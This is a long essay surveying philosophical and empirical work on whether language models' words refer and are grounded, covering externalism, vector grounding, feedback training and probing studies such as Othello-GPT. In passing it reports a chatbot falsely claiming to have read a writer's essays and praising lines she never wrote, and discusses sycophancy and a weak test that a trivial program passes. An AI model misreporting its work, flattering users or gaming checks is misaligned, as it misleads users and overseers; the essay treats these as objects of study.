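The objection is that surface regularities also lower the loss. Suppose the novel has ten characters. A model that gives each a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.30 on the murderer's name. Now suppose the model has learned that the murderer in such books is seldom the detective, the victim or the first person the police arrest, and that patterns like these leave four equally likely candidates. The penalty falls to 1.39, even though the model has used no clues. If it had solved the case and given the murderer's name a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be 0.11.

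Solving the case therefore reduces training loss only slightly. The further gain of 1.28 applies to a single token, so in a novel of 100,000 tokens it lowers the average loss by about 0.000013. A model with limited capacity can reduce its loss more in other ways, such as by matching the author's style. A review in its training data may also give away the ending. The argument shows that a perfect predictor would have to follow plots, but not how well any actual model does so.

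The argument gives a reason to expect more from large models than from small ones. Once a model has learned the simple regularities, the loss it can still avoid must come from tokens like the murderer's name. Wang and colleagues found that explicit reasoning and long-range dependence come late in training, which is consistent with this argument, although a late drop in loss could still come from a more elaborate shortcut.

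Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, cites several studies in which models used shortcuts that ignore what a prompt means. Moore accepts that with enough data and parameters a model could become indistinguishable from a person over a text channel, but doubts that anyone could afford it. Moore extrapolated from results for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and estimated that perfect scores on a range of English tasks would take about 4 trillion parameters and a billion dollars, which seemed infeasible. Kimi K3 is already close to that size, which weakens the objection about cost but not the one about shortcuts.

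### When assertions reveal meaning

For simplified languages, researchers have proved when text is enough and when it is not. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from lines of code such as these:

`x = 3`

`assert x == 3`

Like the unit tests in Java code, the second line gives a reader evidence that two expressions have the same value.

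To find the limits of this, they imagine a learner with the best possible access to such information. It can pick any two expressions, e and e′, and any context κ (the text to the left and right of them), and get a truthful answer to whether e and e′ have the same value there. The learner must turn each expression into a representation after a finite number of questions. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot ask questions, can always tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

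The argument depends on a property called strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if every expression e has the same value, written ⟦e | κ⟧, in every context κ where e is valid. Simple arithmetic has this property because 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears, but Python lacks it because x can be 2 in one program and 3 in another.

The learner can always succeed on strongly transparent languages. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shorter ones first, and compares the expression with each until it finds one of equal value. Given 2+2, it tries 0, 1, 2 and 3 and stops at 4. Given 1+3, it also stops at 4, so it gives both expressions the same representation. The search always ends because, if no earlier string matches, it eventually reaches the expression itself.

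The negative result concerns a family of languages that differ only in the value of a constant, M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program contains a number n and a function, `leq()`, that returns whether n is less than M. The learner has to find out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose it asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000 and is told "same" each time. Those answers fit an infinite M, for which the two always agree, but they also fit M = 1,001, for which the two differ once n reaches 1,001. However many values of n the learner tries, some finite M is larger than all of them, so no learner can get every language in the family right.

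Merrill and colleagues conclude that models without grounding appear fundamentally limited in their ability to understand. This seems too strong. If n has a known maximum of a million, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The task is impossible because the range is unlimited and no mistakes are allowed. Watching the programs run wouldn't help either, since any finite number of outputs leaves the same doubt. The difficulty is generalizing from finite evidence, which people who can see and touch things also face.

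The setting also differs from English. In the formal languages, the surrounding text fixes the value of every expression, whereas the meaning of "that dog" depends on where someone is pointing. The answers the learner receives are always true, while real text contains lies, jokes and mistakes. The learner can also ask whatever it likes, but a language model has only what people happened to write. A sentence such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" works much like an assertion in code, but people have little reason to write many of them. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages, and they expect English to be, if anything, harder than code.

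Real models behave roughly as the proofs suggest. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports an experiment with models trained only on expressions in a simple logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently compare and evaluate expressions. When the researchers removed transparency and kept everything else the same, this ability dropped substantially.

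In 2022 William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved a more hopeful result about entailment, which holds when the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. Their proof concerns an ideal language model that has learned the exact probability of every text, and it assumes that writers are truthful and avoid redundancy. They would rarely follow "Mary owns a poodle" with "Mary owns a dog", because the second sentence adds nothing. One could therefore test whether one sentence entails another by using the model's probabilities for the pair. But real writers repeat themselves to explain or to sum up. Merrill, Linzen and others later found that, with real models and text, the test worked better in reverse, with a relatively high probability for the second sentence suggesting entailment.

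### The permutation objection

Even where the proofs succeed, the learner finds out only that 2+2 and 1+3 go together with 4, not that they stand for the number four. The philosopher Hilary Putnam popularized a general objection of this kind: a structure of relations fits many different sets of things, so the relations alone do not determine what the words refer to.

Take a world with three animals, a dog, a cat and a mouse. The dog chases the cat and the cat chases the mouse. A text about them says that Rex chases Tom, that Tom chases Pip, and that Pip does not chase Rex. On the ordinary reading, Rex is the dog, Tom the cat and Pip the mouse. Now shift every name along by one animal and shift the meaning of "chases" to match:

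| Word | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rex | the dog | the cat |
| Tom | the cat | the mouse |
| Pip | the mouse | the dog |
| chases | dog → cat, cat → mouse | cat → mouse, mouse → dog |

All three sentences are still true. There are six ways to assign three names to three animals, and for each of them some reading of "chases" makes the whole text true. More text does not reduce the number, because we can reinterpret each new word in the same way. Adding a sentence to specify what "chases" refers to doesn't help either, because we can also reinterpret "refers". This is a direct problem for Piantadosi and Hill's claim that having the right relationships allows you to determine the reference.

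The usual reply is that the shifted readings are available only if "chases" can stand for any set of pairs. If it has to mean chasing, only one of the six assignments makes the text true. Fixing the meaning of one word can therefore settle the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that text-trained models need only a few examples linking words to things before the rest of their structure aligns with things too.

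A system might even link words to things without labelled examples, by matching the distances between words to the distances between things. Suppose a model has learned from text how similarly three colour words are used, and the distances between them are 3, 7 and 8. A camera separately measures how alike three colours look, and those distances are also 3, 7 and 8. Only one of the six ways to pair the words with the colours matches every distance. If all the distances were 5, all six would. Researchers have aligned the word representations of two languages without using any translations, so real vocabularies are asymmetrical enough for something similar to work between languages.

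According to this reply, the relations between words are important to reference. Text alone is still not enough, because the camera supplies information that the text could not. Scale would also help, because a model with a more accurate map of how words relate would need fewer outside clues to connect them to things.

One can also accept the objection and deny that language refers to the world. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, agrees that a model represents only where "red" falls in relation to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck". He concludes that human language does not describe the world either, and that it serves to generate more language, imagery and action. His opening example counts against this conclusion. He imagines someone finding a rule that predicts the right half of an ancient clay tablet from the left half, and admits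 that we might still ask what the symbols mean. The rule's success shows that language is predictable, but predictable language can still be about something.

### Reference through a community

Externalists answer the permutation objection differently. They hold that "Rex" refers to the dog because someone gave the dog that name and others started using it. They therefore reject the shifted reading, which fits the text but assigns "Rex" to something other than the dog that was given the name.

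Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They describe a picnic where ants form a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

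Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article making the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is false and in fact describes Gödel, but his message is still about Peano. So his beliefs cannot connect the name to the man. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

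They borrow two more examples from Putnam. In the first, Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", yet each population's word referred to its own liquid. In the second example, many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have said something false, because they use "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches.

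Language models are trained on text in which people have used words to refer to things. If Luke can inherit the reference of "Peano" from one line of text, a model that reads the same line might too. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant community, and that its lack of senses does not rule out membership. They do not claim to have shown that models do inherit reference.

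They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through a text screen. Izzy learns to use the screen and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and this may be why we so readily count him as one of us. The example shows that isolation does not prevent reference, but not that a system without such wants can refer.

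Externalists are also partly answering a different question from Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words it produces do refer. Bender and Koller's octopus could write "coconut", and the word could refer to coconuts, even though the octopus would not recognize a coconut if it saw one.

### Objections to inherited reference

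In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history alone is not enough to give it reference. Saul Kripke, who gave the standard account of how names pass from speaker to speaker, wrote that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who takes the name "Napoleon" from history books and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so their use of the name does not refer to the emperor.

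Ostertag also asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Wherever people have applied the word to water, oxygen was also present, so the word's history leads back to both. Chemists' usage doesn't settle the matter, because they don't reserve the word for pure samples of H₂O. They also ask for a glass of water or a warm water bath, and what counts as water depends on what they are doing. To explain which uses count, one has to appeal to the beliefs and abilities that the word's history was meant to make unnecessary.

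This shows that something besides history is needed to fix what "water" refers to in the first place, but later speakers may not need to supply it again. A child defers to the community without any theory of reference. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to defer to the community, and they leave open whether language models can have such an intention.

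Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply in *On the referential capacity of language models* as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on the speaker's mind. They note that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds. The histories of "democracy" and "love" don't clearly lead back to any object. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. This objection fairly limits the scope of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, but it doesn't refute their claim about "Peano".

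Their deeper objection is that words themselves never refer, and that people can use words to refer only because of mental structures that language models lack. Baggio and Murphy think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow if a model learned from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and wrote as well as one trained on Wikipedia. But an externalist can agree, because no history connects the ants' "Peano" to Peano.

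Baggio and Murphy also acknowledge a practical difficulty for internalists. If "Peano" in a model's output has no connection to Peano, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under an interpretation that a reader chooses, and nobody can judge the output against the facts. Baggio and Murphy suggest saying that the text is *about* Peano, or about electrons, although the system does not refer to them. For anyone checking a summary of physics papers, this is much the same as reference.

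### Meaning without a mind

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that intentions fix the meaning of words, even for people, and so avoid the question of what a model intends. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and loses the point. A doctor means to remind their child about a school test but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In both cases the words kept their ordinary meaning although the speaker intended something else.

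On this account, a string of letters is a word because of the process that selected it and the history behind it. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for noise. In training, a model has to predict "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences and "din" and "banging" near others, so it develops different internal states for the two. When it later writes "racket", one of these states helps produce the word, much as an entry in a person's mental vocabulary does. When a wave leaves the same letters in the sand, no such state helps produce them.

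Stone and Stojnić make a similar argument about pronouns. Readers find this sentence odd: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The parallel between the two halves makes "her" refer to Reagan, and the sentence still sounds wrong if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that the rules of the language determine what a pronoun refers to, so a chatbot can use pronouns meaningfully without having intentions. This answers part of Baggio and Murphy's worry about context, but it doesn't explain what place a chatbot's "here" refers to.

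Stone and Stojnić want chatbots' words to have meaning mainly because this allows people to criticize what chatbots say. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read every word and praised lines she had never written. Calling these claims false assumes that ChatGPT's sentences meant something. They stress that none of this requires the model to have a mind, and that calling its output meaningful doesn't amount to recommending it.

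Other philosophers require much more. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* reports that Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the output of language models literally meaningless. Leighton points out that this verdict follows almost automatically from the theory of meaning one starts with, since models fail by definition if the theory requires communicative intentions. Conversely, Stone and Stojnić's account requires so little that even a program that doesn't learn can satisfy it, as long as it retrieves passages of text and combines paraphrases of them.

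### What each view predicts about larger models

If the conceptual role view is right, the internal states of larger models should relate to each other more closely as human concepts do. Performance should improve gradually with size, including on questions that no text has answered, such as how a post office might cancel a stamp made of pheromones. The improvement should remain when a test is changed to remove its surface cues. If larger models improved only on questions that resembled their training text, this would count against the view, or at least against the idea that models learn conceptual roles by predicting text.

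Piantadosi and Hill thought the trend was already visible in 2022. They cite evidence that models' representations had come to match human judgements more closely as performance improved, and that larger models were more like people in that beliefs about the world influenced their logical reasoning. Part of this evidence compares ELMo, BERT and GPT-3, which differ in design and training text as well as size, so that comparison cannot show how much scale contributed. Piantadosi and Hill also expect text to leave gaps, including in models' ability to simulate how their actions would change their surroundings. More text of the same kind might not fill these gaps.

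Externalists have no reason to expect reference to improve with size. When GPT-2 advised Robinson to give the bear all his sticks, the advice was bad, but it was about bears. A larger model gives better advice about the same animals. Scale could still matter if reference requires the implicit intention that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open, and if only larger models develop it. A model could then begin to refer once it was large enough. For Stone and Stojnić there is no such threshold, and GPT-2's words were as meaningful as those of any later model.

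## The view that training feedback, not size, connects words to things

Externalists trace the reference of a model's words to the community that wrote its training text. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière agree that this link matters but think grounding requires more (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023, revised 2025). They hold that a model's internal states are about things only if training kept those states because they carry information about those things. Training with feedback on whether answers are true could meet this condition in a small model as well as a large one.

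The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to neural networks. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with the vectors. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the strings in Harnad's dictionary. But this similarity only relates vectors to each other, and something still has to connect at least some of them to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière want a connection that holds whether or not anyone interprets the output. They do not claim that a model with such a connection understands language or has a mind.

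### Five kinds of grounding

They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding, in the sense used so far, ties both the word "Paris" and a map of Paris to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as "football" to the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
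- Communicative grounding is the joint work of conversation partners that Clark and Brennan describe.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of facts. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by searching a store of medical rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as basic because the other kinds link representations to further representations. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, but a stored image of a dog is itself a representation, and something must make it an image of dogs. If it represents dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance provides the grounding. A database entry about dogs needs the same explanation, and two speakers who agree on how to use "dog" rely on whatever already connects their thoughts to dogs. The one exception is a word like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences it allows. Cojocariu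 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that only referential grounding matters here but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

This ranking concerns what explains meaning, so communicative grounding may matter just as much to someone talking to a chatbot.

### When an internal state is about something

The account of content comes from the philosophy of biology and cognitive science, and it starts with information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view activate them. Carrying information can't be enough for content, since every effect carries information about its cause. The system must also use the information, as an animal uses signals from those cells to find food.

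A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Some drawings make people see a triangle whose sides nobody has drawn. The cells fire although no edge is there, so their signal is a mistake. To call it a mistake, one has to say what the cells' function is, meaning what they are supposed to do. On the standard view, function depends on history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function. Learning during a lifetime can select for effects in a similar way.

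An internal state therefore represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses it for that information, and evolution or learning kept it for that reason.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the condition about information. The models' link to the world runs through the people who wrote the training text, but most people's link to enriched uranium is indirect too. It is harder to show that training selects internal states for what they indicate about the world, and the argument for this relies on training feedback.

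### A worked example

Rome lies slightly farther north than New York, at a latitude of about 41.9 degrees compared with 40.7. Many people would guess the opposite, because Rome is warmer. Suppose a model has picked up two internal states from text. One varies with a city's latitude, and the other with how cold writers make the city sound. Asked which of two cities is farther north, the model names the first with probability

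P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + bC))

L is +1 if the latitude state points to the first city and −1 if it points to the second. C is defined the same way for the coldness state. The weights a and b set how much each state counts, and both start at 1.

For Oslo and Rome, both states point to Oslo, so the sum is 2 and the model answers "Oslo" with probability 0.88. For Rome and New York, latitude points to Rome and coldness to New York, so the sum is 0 and the model gives each city a probability of 0.50.

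Now a judge who knows the facts marks "Rome" as correct. One ordinary training step raises the weight of each state that pointed to the right answer and lowers the weight of each that pointed to the wrong one. With a step size of 1, each of these weights changes by the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, here 0.5. So a rises to 1.5 and b falls to 0.5, and the probability of "Rome" rises to 0.73. The probability of the answer about Oslo stays at 0.88.

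Over many such pairs, training makes the model rely on the latitude state and ignore the other state. The latitude state stays in use because it varies with latitude, so on this account its function is to carry information about latitude. If its value for some small town is wrong, the state misrepresents the town, and an answer based on it is false rather than meaningless. A model that often makes things up can therefore still be grounded.

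Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the point with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. In their example, judges rank answers only by how true they are. Coelho Mollo and Millière think ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, since whether advice helps someone depends on what happens when they follow it.

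### Why pretraining may not be enough

In pretraining, the right answer is whatever the writer wrote. Rome is farther north than New York, but if most of the text said the opposite, relying on a state that tracks coldness to judge latitude would lower the model's loss. The immediate function of a model's states is to predict tokens, and a state can do that without tracking anything outside the text.

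Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that predicting tokens can sometimes select for states that track the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model with limited capacity may do better to keep track of the situation than to memorize descriptions. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board, and its predictions changed when researchers altered that record. But the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal in every position, while nothing determines the next sentence of a conversation so strictly. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect pretraining to ground a model's states only in limited domains.

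Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set a weaker requirement. They hold that a set of weights already has a function because of its role in reducing the training loss, much as natural selection gives functions to the states of animals. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that this is enough, because the model must serve that function through internal states that map onto external ones. The two positions are closer than they look, since a model that gets its function from the loss may serve it either by mapping the world or by some shortcut, and experiments are needed to find out which.

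The distinction between pretraining and training on feedback is also less clear than the argument suggests. A cartographer's sentence about where Rome is was based on measurements, and pretraining penalizes a model for predicting that sentence badly. A rater who compares two answers for half a minute may have checked nothing. The cartographer's sentence may well depend more closely on where Rome is than the rater's judgment does, even though raters can be told to reward truth and nobody gives pretraining that aim.

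Grindrod also finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pretraining produces most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and grounding are separate matters. Simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system might do impressive work without such states. The reply is fair, but if it is right, a model's grounding would explain little of what the model can do.

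### Images and bodies

If selection is what grounds words, sensors are not necessary, because feedback on truth can select the states of a model that has only seen text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensors are not sufficient either. Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions. Its states carry information about dogs, but its training rewards only correct matching, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the states have the function of tracking dogs.

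A robot body may add nothing to grounding for a similar reason. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps that a robot carries out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's parameters. RT-2's developers instead trained the model itself to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. Physical success then helps to select the model's internal states, so the body contributes to grounding through the feedback.

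The conclusion about CLIP is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A caption usually accompanies a photograph because it describes what the photograph shows, so a state that responds to dogs helps CLIP match captions to photographs. A state that responds to latitude helps a chatbot satisfy a well-informed judge for much the same reason. If the judge's choices can select for the state that responds to latitude, it is unclear why captions can't select for the one that responds to dogs.

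### Raters reward what they approve of

The judges in the worked example knew that Rome is farther north than New York. If a rater believes the opposite, the same training step lowers the weight on latitude to 0.5 and raises the weight on coldness to 1.5, and the probability of "Rome" falls to 0.27. The feedback still selects a state just as effectively, but that state matches the rater's mistake.

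Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that approval is a fact about the world, specifically about what a group of raters likes. A model can track this fact closely while its statements become less accurate. Reynolds describes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, as accurate tracking of the wrong target. In some experiments, human feedback has made models more convincing without making them more correct. Feedback can also work against communicative grounding, for example when preference optimization makes a model ask fewer clarifying questions.

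Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which developers made factual accuracy a criterion. This excludes raters who were told to reward charm, but not raters who try to reward truth and get it wrong. Occasional mistakes do no harm on questions most raters get right, since the visual cortex also evolved through many imperfect trials. But if most raters share a misconception, the account implies that training selected for it.

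If raters always know the answer, the latitude state carries information both about latitude and about what the raters believe. It was useful in training for both reasons, so its usefulness doesn't settle which of the two it represents. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, report a complaint of this kind by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that functions leave content indeterminate. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if one judges a theory of content by what it explains. By that standard, "latitude" is the better description if the model's answers follow latitude even where raters would be wrong. Training can encourage this only if it includes some questions on which the true answer differs from the one raters would approve, and rewards the true one.

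Reynolds holds that ratings steer a model towards truth only to the extent that the rater relies on something that depends on the facts, such as records, a tool's output or the result of an action. A rater with an atlas would have marked "Rome" as correct.

### Tasks that a program can check

Reynolds objects to using the single label "post-training" for both training on ratings and training on tasks that a program checks, because program-checked training does not depend on raters' preferences. The standard used to set the reward matters more than how much post-training a model receives.

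Checked tasks answer the objection about approval only for what the check tests. If the only test of the function `twice` from the Java example is that it returns 14 when given 7, a program that returns 14 for every number passes. A proof checker leaves less room for this because it verifies each step, but it does not verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. These checks could ground states that track numbers or the behaviour of programs, which extends what Bender and Koller already allowed for Java with unit tests, but they do not help to ground words like "dog" or "Rome".

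Answer keys extend training feedback to a wider range of facts. For example, a program can compare a model's answer about Rome's latitude with a table of coordinates. The table is itself text, but surveyors produced it by measuring, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept links that run through other people's contact with the world. Feedback based on the table can therefore favor answers that match the actual latitude without relying on a rater's impression, although training will also pass any error in the table on to the model.

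The correction also stops when training does. Reynolds notes that a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still cannot determine whether today's figure is right. If Rome elects a new mayor next month, the model's parameters will not change, and it will keep naming the old mayor unless it can look the answer up. A well-grounded model can therefore be unreliable about anything recent, because reference does not give it the ability to detect new errors. Reynolds does not dispute that the model's words refer to Rome.

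### Reference without understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network that, by chance, has exactly the same parameters as a trained chatbot and so would give the same answers. On their account, its states would still represent nothing, because no process selected them, and none of its answers would count as correct or incorrect. A brief period of training with feedback would begin to change this.

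Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, and whether models might do just as well without it. The accidental chatbot suggests that they might. This kind of grounding is a fact about how a model was produced, and it adds nothing to what the model can do now. Grounding can still explain why the parameters have the values they do, since nobody obtains a working chatbot by chance. It also gives a basis for calling some outputs errors, but deciding whether to trust an answer requires other evidence.

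Havlík goes further and calls referential grounding a myth. Pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" cannot fix the meaning of "cat", because the word also covers cats that nobody present has ever seen. This objection weakens Harnad's remedy more than it weakens an account based on selection, which does not depend on pointing. Havlík instead grounds the meaning of each word in a body of text as a whole. The text must be large enough that adding more would not change the meanings of its parts, so on this view more data helps only up to a point. But this view faces the permutation objection directly, since relations within a body of text fit many different sets of things.

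*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) suggests that it is a mistake to picture reference as a single link between a word and an object. People connect "Paris" with the city through maps, memories, news reports and much else, and they correct each other when someone confuses it with Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organized set of connections a referential profile. A language model has no memories or perceptions of Paris, but it can acquire a derivative profile from text. It might reliably treat Paris as the capital of France in one context and as the site of the Louvre in another, but it would lack the parts of a human profile that depend on having been there.

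If Rhee is right, "Do the model's words refer?" may have no yes-or-no answer. The proposal also gives scale a role, because training needs many examples of each part of a profile, in varied contexts, to make that part stable. However, we would also expect a system that had learned only which words go together to sort the uses of "Paris" correctly. Rhee replies that people use the same outward signs to judge whether other people refer to Paris. That is true, but they also know that other people, unlike a language model, can travel there.

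### What this view predicts about larger models

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, grounding should depend on the kind of feedback a model received in training, not on its number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters whose answers were checked against good answer keys could be better grounded than a trillion-parameter model trained to give answers people like.

This view is hard to test directly because it is about why training kept a state. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, examined an agent in a simple simulated world and a set of pretrained word vectors. They found evidence in both cases that a particular mechanism contributed to success, but could not establish in either case that it had survived training for that reason. Switching a state off shows what it does now, but finding out why training kept it requires other methods,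 such as comparing training runs.

One could test this view by making two copies each of a small and a large model pretrained on the same data, then training one copy of each on human ratings and the other on answers checked against reliable records. All four would then answer new questions on which popular belief is wrong, like the one about Rome and New York. If the view is right, checked feedback would help at both sizes, and greater size would do little to correct the copies trained on ratings. The larger of those copies might even reproduce the raters' misconceptions more faithfully.

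Size could still matter, because feedback selects among states the model already has. If the small model never formed a state that varies with latitude, the judge's approval of "Rome" cannot reinforce one, and a modest amount of feedback may not create one. Larger models may have more such states. If models that have only been through pretraining contain states that track real places, and larger models use those states more, that would favour Goldstein and Levinstein's less demanding standard and give scale a larger part in grounding than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow.

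## Do larger models represent the world that text describes?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denies that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world. Researchers can test this by looking for a world model inside a language model. One convincing example would refute the denial as a general claim, but not Bender and Koller's milder position, which allowed that a language model's internal states partly reflect meaning. They would expect those states to reflect meaning only partly, however large the model became. The conceptual role view predicts that models will match human concepts more closely as they grow. The answer makes little difference to externalists. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect feedback to matter more than size.

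### How to read an internal state

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector, h. A linear probe estimates some property, such as a city's latitude, by multiplying that vector by a set of weights, W:

ŷ = Wh

Researchers leave the language model unchanged, collect h for many cities whose latitudes they know, and choose the W that makes the errors small. They then test the probe on other cities. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in latitude that the estimates account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

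A probe can score well even if the model doesn't store latitudes. Suppose h has three numbers, each 1 or 0, that show whether a city is in Italy, Norway or Egypt. A probe whose weights W are 42, 62 and 27 estimates Rome's latitude at 42 degrees, which is almost right, but it also gives 42 for Milan and Palermo. This model stores only countries, and the latitudes are in W, which the researchers fitted using an atlas.

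Information can also be present in h without affecting anything the model does. Even a network with random parameters turns different inputs into different vectors, so a probe can recover something from it. Researchers therefore compare trained networks with untrained ones. They also change h in the middle of a calculation and watch the output. If shifting h in the direction that the probe associates with "farther north" changes the model's answers about which city is farther north, and a random shift of the same size doesn't, the model uses that information.

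### A board inside a game model

The best-known intervention of this kind was on Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "C5", with no board, colours or rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test for memorization, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

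Linear probes misread at least 20 percent of the board's squares, not much better than the rate of about 27 percent for an untrained network. Adding a layer to the probe cut the error to 1.7 percent, while the error for the same probe on an untrained network stayed above 25 percent. Li and colleagues then altered the network's internal states until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well on positions that cannot arise in legal play, which the network cannot have memorized.

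The linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. If one internal value is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no single weight can turn the value into "black". A linear probe for "mine" or "yours" classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, and adding the probe's direction to the internal states changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method.

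Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer of the network than the complete board did. This suggests that the network uses simpler rules as well as its record of the board when few squares are empty. Altering the board record still changed its predictions in these endgames, so it seems to use both methods together.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99 percent accuracy. This is strong evidence that predicting the next token can produce a record of something that never appears in the training data. It's weaker evidence about English, because its rules are much looser, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note.

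### Colours, directions and places

The first evidence from ordinary language concerned colour words. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a dataset in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They placed each common colour word in CIELAB, a space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look, and compared those positions with the words' vectors in BERT and two similar models. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of similarities come in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

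When tested on how well its representations of 18 common colour words matched the way the colours look, a large version of BERT scored between 0.16 and 0.26 at its best layer, depending on the sentences around the words. Three smaller versions scored only 0.08 to 0.11. Size helped, but little of this structure needs a large network, since an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector scored 0.23, and counts of which words appear close together scored up to 0.17. The way writers combine colour words with other words already roughly preserves how the colours relate visually.

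A different test measures how much help a model needs to connect such a layout to something outside the text. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models of several sizes, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, a few examples linking words to colours or to positions in a grid. A model might see what "left" means in a grid written out as text, and then have to apply "right" in a similar grid. They reported that the smaller models struggled, while the largest also handled several concepts that the examples had not covered. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's suggestion that a few links can connect a whole structure to things, although the grid was itself text.

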